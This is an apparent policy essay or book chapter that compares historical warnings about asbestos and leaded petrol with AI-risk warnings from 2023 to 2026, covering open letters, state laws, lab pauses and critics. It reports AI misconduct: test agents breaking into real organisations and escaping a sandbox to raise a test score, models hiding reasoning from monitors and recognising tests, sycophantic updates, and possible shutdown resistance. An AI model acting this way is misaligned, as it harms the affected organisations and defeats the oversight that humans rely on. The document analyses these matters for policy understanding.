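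Clarke and Eddy's checklist covers the warning, the decision makers, the warner and the critics. A warning is easy to dismiss if it sounds outlandish or if nothing like the predicted event has ever happened. Decision makers tend to ignore it when no one person is responsible for responding, or when the subject is too technical for them. A warner worth hearing is a proven expert who argues from data and feels personally responsible, though they may be irritating. Clarke and Eddy distrust critics who would lose money or reputation if the warning were true, or who attack the warner instead of the evidence.

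The second half of the book applies this list to warnings that were still unresolved, and the chapter on AI is about Yudkowsky. His case fits much of it. Nothing like superintelligence had happened before, the danger sounded like a film plot, no agency was responsible for it, and many of the critics worked for companies that were building AI. He fits less well as an expert with data, because he was largely self-taught and argued mostly from theory, as there was no dangerous machine to measure. Clarke and Eddy took the danger seriously without claiming to know that he was right.

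The main weakness of the method is that Clarke and Eddy built it from warners who proved right. In the invented example of the solvent, the ministry received 60 letters in 1958, of which five were correct. Suppose that four of the five correct writers fit the checklist, and so do 22 of the 55 mistaken ones. An official who picks everyone who fits will have 26 letters, of which four, or about 15 per cent, are correct. This is better than the 8 per cent he would get by choosing at random, but most of the warners he picks are still wrong. Clarke and Eddy's cases can suggest what share of correct warners fit the checklist, but to learn what share of mistaken ones do, they would have needed to study failed warnings too.

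One of their own examples, the bank analyst Meredith Whitney, shows the difficulty. She warned in 2007 that the American bank Citigroup was in trouble, and the financial crisis proved her right. In 2010 she predicted that American cities and counties would default on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt within about a year. The wave of defaults never came, though she was as confident as she had been in 2007 and had a better reputation.

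## 2023 to 2026: AI warnings reach governments and the public

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people were soon talking to a machine in ordinary language. Most earlier warnings about AI had described machines that did not exist. From 2023, people who built or studied AI warned governments directly, usually in short public letters that hundreds or thousands of others signed. Officials replied but rarely did what the letters asked.

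### The letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the 2015 open letter, published another called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signers asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no laboratory paused. The signers included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter was published.

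Some critics thought the signers were worried about the wrong things. Timnit Gebru, who had helped measure errors in face-analysis software, replied with three colleagues that the letter ignored harms AI companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of fake text and images.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google so that he could speak freely. The statement was easy to sign partly because it contained no specific proposals, but this also meant that officials who agreed with it had no guidance on what to do.

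Governments moved quickly. In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety. In October President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained the largest models and to share the results of safety tests. In November, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most advanced AI might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration set no limits on AI development, but it led to a regular scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, and Britain set up an institute to test new models.

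The American government's interest did not last. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later Vice President J. D. Vance told another summit, in Paris, that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

### A veto in California

In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they had called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. The lack of detail made the warning hard for officials to check, although the confidentiality agreements may partly explain it.

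That August the California legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if they neglected precautions and a model then caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

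Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, so it could cover an expensive model doing harmless work and miss a cheap one in a dangerous setting. This was a fair criticism of the bill as a general AI law, but a weaker one given its aim of preventing catastrophes. The largest models were the most likely to help someone cause a catastrophe, and training cost was a reasonable way to identify them in 2024.

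A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who report dangers. New York followed in December 2025 with a similar law that takes effect in 2027. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI.

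### From a ban to a brake

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. The signers wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that developing superintelligence would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, and Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, joined them. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the statement, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the proposal.

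Company leaders preferred to write their own warnings. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a 20,000-word essay on the risks of AI. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Later that year, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to greet another tree.

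On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers by the next day, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

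The open letter from frontier lab employees called for the ability to pace AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. David Collingridge would have approved of keeping the ability to change course. OpenAI endorsed the effort and said the world might one day need to pace AI development. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argued that it would be too late to coordinate if nobody had laid the groundwork beforehand. The request was modest enough for rivals to sign together, but it left open who would decide when to slow down and on what evidence.

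### Agents that reached real organisations

AI companies test whether their agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can break into computers. The agents are supposed to attack only practice targets. Between July and September 2026, four companies admitted that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names a second victim of OpenAI's agents.

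| Company | Date of disclosure | Organisations its agents entered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | At least two, Hugging Face and Modal Labs |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three, which it did not name |
| Meta | 5 August | One |
| Google | 18 September | Three, the previous May |

Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. Google disclosed its own cases about four months after they happened, and only when the Wall Street Journal asked. The companies' earlier silence was therefore poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong. Similarly, asbestos deaths were missing from the record in 1906 mainly because nobody had counted them.

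OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI published a brief on the case on 21 September. Wright (2026) summarises the panel's main findings in *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*: agents with a seemingly harmless task can set themselves dangerous intermediate goals, organise themselves into hierarchies and try to hide what they have done.

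The harm was small compared with the catastrophes described in the letters, and testers had asked some of these agents to hack something. In Meta's case, a set-up mistake had left the model connected to the internet. Even so, people who warned about loss of control could now point to a dated event and a named victim, which an official could investigate, whereas Wiener could cite only a program that played draughts.

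### What the incidents changed

OpenAI reacted first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training its models. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The breach clearly caused the pause in training and probably contributed to the decision to halt the release.

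A laboratory that slows down alone falls behind, and if its rivals slow down, it can gain by carrying on. So all the laboratories may keep racing even if each would prefer a slower race. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and escaping it usually takes a law or an agreement that outsiders can check.

On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* gives his two reasons: the growing role of AI in developing better AI and the attack on Hugging Face. Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* that Amodei thought a more capable group of agents might be able to take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months.

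Anthropic's CEO proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic adopted the first step on its own. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but they can't make it slow down. Musk supported the call for a slowdown. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back what they had developed.

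Trump refused to slow the industry. On 19 September he posted that his government would not "in any way hinder or stifle" its growth and that the existing courts could deal with wrongdoing. Ten days later he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and more oversight by their boards. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial reprinted in The Korea Times, called the accord a useful start. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can sue a company for breaking it.

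Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI was approaching a tipping point. He was relying on a letter from the AI Security Institute, a British testing body founded in 2023. The institute wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute also said it was highly uncertain.

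In *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office sets out Burnham's plans to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and to seek a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, when Britain leads it in 2027. But the bill he promised to pass deals with cybersecurity in essential services and does not limit AI models. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, the British institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year.

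On the same day, Anthropic said it would delay the initial training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI for research on future ones. Amodei attributed the delay to higher standards, not to any particular incident. He also asked for laws that would require independent tests and block models that reach dangerous levels of ability without better safeguards.

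He argued that six weeks was a substantial delay, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks out of 26 would still make as much progress in the other 20 weeks as it had made in 40 weeks a year earlier. The delay might matter a good deal in the race between companies, but it hardly slows AI progress compared with 2025.

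By the start of December, the incidents had changed what companies did and what some politicians said, but neither the US federal government nor the UK government had set a new binding limit on the most capable models in response. The laws in California, New York and the European Union all predated the incidents. California's law defines a reportable incident mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, so developers may not have to report a break-in during a test if nobody is hurt.

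### Companies that warn about their own products

The heads of the leading AI companies say publicly that their products might be catastrophic, whereas the makers of asbestos and leaded petrol denied that theirs were dangerous to the public. Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that people might lose control of advanced AI. In October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described the summer's break-ins as early warning shots.

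Many people suspect that AI developers' warnings about their own products are advertising, because saying that a product might take over the world also implies that it is extremely powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, and critics remembered the episode as a publicity stunt. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January 2026 essay read partly as "a positioning statement".

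Others suspect that AI companies warn of danger to win rules that favour them. A large company can afford licences and safety tests that would ruin a small one. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license powerful models. That October Andrew Ng, who in 2015 had thought it too early to worry about superintelligence, accused some large companies of spreading fear of extinction to get rules that would hurt open-source competitors.

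OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have applied to the richest companies and spared most small ones. Time magazine reported that OpenAI had also lobbied European officials in 2022 to weaken parts of the AI Act. Companies that wanted heavy regulation to protect them would probably have welcomed at least one of these laws. More likely, they want to choose the rules themselves, as companies in any industry often do.

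There is also good evidence that company leaders believe at least some of what they say. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he began working on the risks in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. More importantly, people with no AI model to sell give similar warnings, including Bengio, Hinton and the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute.

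Employees sometimes warn without their employers' approval. According to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, Axios reported in autumn 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their most advanced unreleased models could be released safely. Some of the models had reportedly concealed their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Anonymous employees have little to gain from publicity, but outsiders can't check their claims until the companies open their models to inspection.

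Actions that require a sacrifice are usually more convincing than words. Anthropic's decision in November to delay the release of its next AI model seemed to be such an action, since Amodei called it a significant concession. Yet the company's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it was announced, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, links the rise to the announcement. One day's trading can't show why investors bought, but if caution raises the share price, a delay is weaker evidence of sincerity.

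Some of the strongest criticism of Anthropic came from people who also fear AI's risks. On 18 November, the day before the company first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and dozens of prominent people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors while racing to build AI that improves itself. The centre had also organised the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei signed. The new statement had more than 1,000 signers within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

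The signers disagree about almost everything else. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute wants AI development to slow down, while Guillaume Verdon, an engineer, founded a movement to speed it up. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, critics pointed out that Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate, and the Center for AI Safety alleged that it had tried to weaken state bills. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes Tegmark complaining that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public and boast to investors about the same technology in private.

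If these charges are true, they are a good reason not to trust Anthropic to regulate itself. They don't show that its warnings are false, because a company can act against a warning that is correct. Amodei's defence is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. That may be right, but, as with the atomic bomb, everyone developing the technology can say the same of a rival.

### Warnings to investors

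Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a document that describes the risks to investors. Under a 1933 law, investors can sue if the document misstates or omits something important, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can't sue on those terms over an essay on a chief executive's website.

In its IPO filing of 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The company also wrote that models might resist being shut down and that it might not have time to make new ones safe. The risks filled 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing of its rival SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

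The list of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing is weaker evidence of danger than it looks. Lawyers have good reason to list even remote risks, because a company is much easier to sue over a risk it left out. Long lists are also becoming common for new technologies. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports 69,800 words on risk from Anthropic, 50,400 from the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 from Meta, which went public in 2012. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* (IBTimes UK) says the passage about behaviour "resembling blackmail" refers to future systems and does not claim that Claude, Anthropic's current model, behaves this way.

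The filing may matter more as evidence of what Anthropic knew. Lawyers had to extract private papers from the tobacco companies to show that the firms understood the danger. But with this filing on record, it would be hard for Anthropic to claim that nobody foresaw serious harm by an AI agent. The company acknowledges that the law on harm by automated agents is unsettled. By late November plaintiffs had begun suing AI companies over loss of control, so courts may decide how much legal weight these warnings carry before legislators do.

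The filing also weakens Tegmark's complaint that Anthropic says different things in public and in private. It describes the way each version of Claude helps to build the next as a "virtuous cycle", according to Mint. It also warns investors that this process could pass on faults that are hard to detect. Both statements are public, so buyers of the shares have had the chance to read them.

### People who think the alarm is overblown

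The Bloomberg editorial argued that experts do not agree that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that newer models often do better than older ones on safety tests. It attributed the incidents of 2026 mainly to flaws in engineering and supervision that ordinary security practices could reduce. It said the hacking was faster or more sophisticated than usual but used no new kind of technique.

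Its point about expert disagreement is correct, but its explanation of the incidents is incomplete. A badly built enclosure explains how the agents got out, but not why OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies to raise a test score. Better security would have contained them this time, and companies should adopt it, but it may work less well against agents that are better at finding gaps.

Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, objects to treating AI as one thing that needs one law. He sees it as a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce, communications and defence, and thinks existing laws in each field need only some changes. He cites Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, in support. Khan wrote that AI has no exemption from existing law, but she added that officials should also pursue new efforts, so she supports less of his argument than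 he suggests.

Existing law works best when someone has already suffered a measurable harm and can name the person responsible. A patient whose doctor relied on a faulty AI system can sue. The threat of a lawsuit is less useful against a disaster that nobody could undo or pay for. Lind's approach is therefore reasonable for most present uses of AI, but it doesn't address the fear of losing control of the most capable systems.

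In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for calm on the more general ground that AI will probably spread slowly, giving society time to adapt. They pointed to inventions such as electricity, which took decades to change the economy because firms had to reorganise their work. The argument is strong for hospitals and law firms, which must decide to adopt a new tool. It applies less well to the break-ins of 2026, because the organisations affected had not chosen to use those agents.

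### How the public responds

Americans grew more worried about AI in 2023 and stayed that way for the next two years. The Pew Research Center regularly asks them whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, and was 50 per cent in June 2025. ChatGPT and the open letters appeared within a few months of each other, so we can't tell from the polls how much of the rise was due to the warnings and how much to ChatGPT itself.

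In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 46 per cent of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Because the question asked about concern, the result does not show how many expected this to happen. Someone can be somewhat concerned about a thing they consider unlikely.

In April and May 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute commissioned that autumn, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute was campaigning for a ban at the time, but the Gallup result suggests that polls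 find support for caution regardless of who commissions them.

However, people rarely vote on this issue, and they can support safety rules in a survey without giving anything up. All these polls also predate the break-ins of 2026. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as a political issue since he took office that July, though this is one politician's impression.

Gebru's objection to the pause letter implied that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harms already happening. In a 2025 study, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that described AI as a threat to human survival, headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or headlines about AI's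 benefits.

The headlines about survival made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people were more concerned about present harms than about extinction. So ordinary readers seem able to hold both worries at once. Warnings of extinction could still crowd out other subjects in parliaments and newspapers, where time and space are limited, but the experiments did not test that.

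There is little direct evidence on whether people tire of repeated warnings about AI. Concern in the Pew surveys held steady through two more years of warnings, which could mean that people had tired of them or that they had already made up their minds. An experiment in which people read a few headlines once can't settle the question either.

Tornado warnings offer better evidence of fatigue. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had proved false. People there had apparently learned to ignore the warnings. But everyone can see within an hour or so whether a tornado warning was right, while most warnings about AI have no date by which they can be checked. Amodei's forecast about agents taking over parts of the internet does have an end date, September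 2027, but he said only that they might be capable of it, so he would not be proved wrong if they hadn't done it by then.

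## Does the historical pattern fit AI?

Asbestos and leaded petrol stayed in use for decades after the first good warnings because the harm was slow to appear, the sellers held much of the evidence, officials had few legal powers, and whole industries depended on the products by the time scientists agreed. AI shares some of these causes and lacks others. A few cannot be judged yet because the gravest harms people predict have not occurred.

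### Can officials know enough in time?

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific review that grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit, called the knowledge problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on weak evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in what AI can do may leave them unprepared, or make the harm impossible to prevent.

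This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but the reason for hurry is different. Collingridge thought waiting was harmful because people come to depend on a technology. With AI, the hazard itself may also change while officials study it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved 2 per cent of them, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 model then solved more than 25 per cent. The paper compares early control of AI to a lockdown in an epidemic, which does most good before anyone knows how bad the disease is. The case for strong measures can therefore weaken while officials wait for better evidence.

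AI has an advantage that asbestos never had, because developers test their models before release and bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test some of them too. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) cites medicine and aviation as fields where compulsory checks worked. After the drug thalidomide caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, the United States required rigorous trials of new medicines. An American or Canadian air passenger's chance of a fatal crash on each departure fell from 1 in 25,000 in 1959 to about 1 in 29 million in recent years. Eguiluz and colleagues credit safety rules for this, though better engines and navigation must have helped.

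But thalidomide's maker had tested the drug too, on rodents, which it hardly harms. A test protects people only if it resembles the way they will use the product. Rare faults are also easy to miss. Anthropic found three break-ins when it reviewed 141,000 test runs in 2026. At that rate, a check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2 per cent chance of finding one. The rate is probably much lower in normal use, because customers seldom ask a model to hack anything, but they also run far more tasks than testers do.

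Unlike asbestos, an AI model can also behave differently when it is being tested. According to the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026), models were more often telling tests apart from real use, which made it harder to test them reliably before release.

Tests before release can't reveal slow harms. If children who rely on chatbots don't learn to write as well, nobody will know for years. So people look for AI's harms before selling it, as they didn't with asbestos, but it isn't clear whether they are finding the harms that matter most.

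### The dispute over evidence-based policy

During the debate over California's SB 1047 in 2024, several of the bill's critics called for "evidence-based" AI policy. The dispute is about how much evidence a government needs before it acts, since hardly anyone wants policy without any. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell compared such calls with the tobacco industry's arguments around 1965 and the oil industry's around 1985. They argued that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks. Researchers can count a face-analysis program's errors much more easily than they can measure a gradual loss of trust in the news, and companies choose which of their own test results to publish.

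Casper and colleagues would still want good evidence before a government limits what a company may sell. They would ask for much less evidence before a government requires companies to register models, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and let outsiders assess the risks, because these rules produce evidence for later decisions. They listed 15 such measures and found that the European Union and all six countries they examined could adopt more of them.

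Rishi Bommasani and a large group of colleagues, including some prominent supporters of evidence-based policy, made similar proposals in *Science* in July 2025. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose their safety practices, track harms afterwards and protect independent researchers. They also wanted officials to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines. That comparison is sensible for misuse but less helpful for loss of control, because search engines pose no similar risk of escaping human control.

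The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. They differ mainly in what they worry about while the evidence is poor. Casper and colleagues fear that companies will use the uncertainty to postpone rules for years, as cigarette makers did. Bommasani and colleagues are more concerned that governments will adopt poorly targeted rules.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, drew lessons from earlier technologies and industries. Three of Bommasani's co-authors led it. The early designers of the internet gave security a low priority, and their successors found those choices hard to undo. Tobacco and oil companies knew more about the dangers of their products than they told the public. The report concluded that evidence should include simulations, hostile testing and historical comparison as well as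 harm that has already happened. It noted that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. Newsom later signed SB 53, a milder law that adopted the report's main ideas about disclosure.

Planning to collect evidence may not be enough. The Public Health Service's committee on leaded petrol asked for further studies in 1926, but the Service never did them. Incident reports are useful only if somebody has to read them and has decided which findings would justify a limit. Kolt and colleagues compared four AI frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union. All four can be revised, but none specifies what information should prompt a revision. Kolt and colleagues think this may not be a defect, because very detailed rules miss whatever their drafters failed to imagine. But it lets a company argue after each incident that it was not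 serious enough to justify a revision.

### How fast to adopt a risky technology

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman built a mathematical model of the evidence dilemma in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In the model, an economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster will strike at some unpredictable time, and some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes danger seem less likely.

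Suppose people initially see a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. After five years without a disaster, the probability that it is dangerous falls to (0.2 × 0.7⁵) / (0.2 × 0.7⁵ + 0.8), or about 4 per cent. Waiting has made adoption much safer. Acemoglu and Lensman found that society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster.

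Their more surprising result is that a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly if the damage from a disaster is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. A sector that switches a year early gains one year of extra output, but if it can't switch back after a disaster, it suffers damage that grows along with the technology. Damage that starts at 1 unit a year and grows by 3 per cent a year adds up to about 27 units over twenty years, compared with about 57 at 10 per cent growth. Without regulation, companies adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage, and a single tax or rule for every sector doesn't fully correct this.

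The model explains precisely why rapid progress can be a reason to slow down, which many people find backwards. But its assumptions favor waiting. In its basic version, people learn just as quickly whether or not they use the technology, whereas companies discover many software faults only through use. The model also leaves out rival countries. And it counts a year without an apparent disaster as evidence of safety, which is right only if people would notice a disaster. With asbestos, thirty years passed without an apparent disaster while people were falling ill from it.

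### A model can be withdrawn, an industry can't

AI has probably become entrenched faster than any of the earlier products. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, a little over three years after ChatGPT appeared. Leaded petrol made up about 90 per cent of the petrol sold in the United States by 1936, thirteen years after it went on sale. Business use of AI is more limited. In a survey published by the consultancy McKinsey in November 2025, 88 per cent of organisations used AI in at least one part of their work, but only about a third had begun to use it widely. The US Census Bureau, which also surveys small firms, finds much lower rates of use.

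Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, said in September 2026 that investors had put $500 billion of venture capital into new AI companies in six months, and that a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $50 billion to build, according to 董's Chinese financial news article *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*. He also said that Nvidia's computers were becoming an asset like commercial aircraft, which owners can lease out or borrow against. Huang was selling the computers, so his claims may be too favourable. But if he is right, a law that slowed AI would cost both AI companies and lenders money, and both would have reason to oppose it.

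Individual models are much easier to correct. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and it withdrew the update within days. An asbestos company could not have removed its product from buildings that quickly. Even so, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, so many users objected that it soon brought the model back for paying customers. Kolt and colleagues point out that one model may support many products, so a single fault can spread to all of them, and withdrawing the model may interrupt them all.

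A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are public, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Huang claimed in the same interview that open models had gone from 20 to 70 per cent of the market. The figure depends heavily on how one measures a market in which many products are free, but withdrawal would be much less useful if open models had a large share.

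A closed model is therefore unlike asbestos, and Collingridge would have considered it fairly easy to correct. But the industry around it resembles the earlier ones, because its data centres are large, expensive and dependent on special infrastructure, the features he warned about. It is not yet clear whether narrower systems could replace the most capable ones as cheaply as butane replaced CFCs in spray cans.

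### What counts as AI?

AI is harder to identify than asbestos, which an inspector could recognize under a microscope, because the term covers spam filters, programs that read X-rays and agents that break into computers. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson lists AI among the loosely defined technologies because people react to the name, arguing for or against the whole category, and laws miss their target. Researchers can also get round such laws with small changes, as they did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

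Lawmakers have tried to solve this by counting the calculations used to train a model. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses serious risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶. Kolt and colleagues cite estimates that the computing used in training grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. Even at fourfold growth, a threshold that only the largest model reaches today would have to rise 64-fold in three years to still cover only the largest. A fixed threshold can also miss a smaller model that better methods have made just as capable.

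*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) reviews a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who would base rules on what a system can do. Such rules would target the danger more directly, but officials would need reliable tests of ability, and models are learning to recognise those tests. AI is harder to control than asbestos, lead and CFCs because it is harder to define.

### Huang: safety as engineering

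In September 2026, Jensen Huang gave the best-known case against the warnings. He founded Nvidia, whose chips run most advanced AI, and led it until he resigned that November, as dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Resigns; Stock Down 10%* (2026) reported. He regards AI as software that has no will and follows the objective its makers give it. In his view, engineers can isolate, test and correct it, so an unsafe system is simply unfinished. Nvidia, he said, devotes about 80 per cent of its research resources to verifying that its chips work. He thinks AI laboratories devote about 80 per cent to making models more capable and 20 per cent to checking them, and that they should reverse the proportions.

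Infobae's *CEO de Nvidia advirtió que “los laboratorios de IA que no puedan* (2026) records that Nvidia's CEO supported outside auditors and expected the computing used for evaluation to rise as much as tenfold. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, he said that laboratories should be closed if they really can't contain their experiments. His rule that nobody should release a product they can't control puts the burden of proof on the seller, as Yandell Henderson wanted for leaded petrol in 1925.

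Huang also argued that alarm does harm because it scares people away from investments that would make AI safer (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*). *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him calling the record of AI doomers "literally horrible" and worrying that young people will skip college because they expect AI to take their jobs. He has a good example in Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Radiologists are still in demand, so a student who took Hinton's advice gave up a good career.

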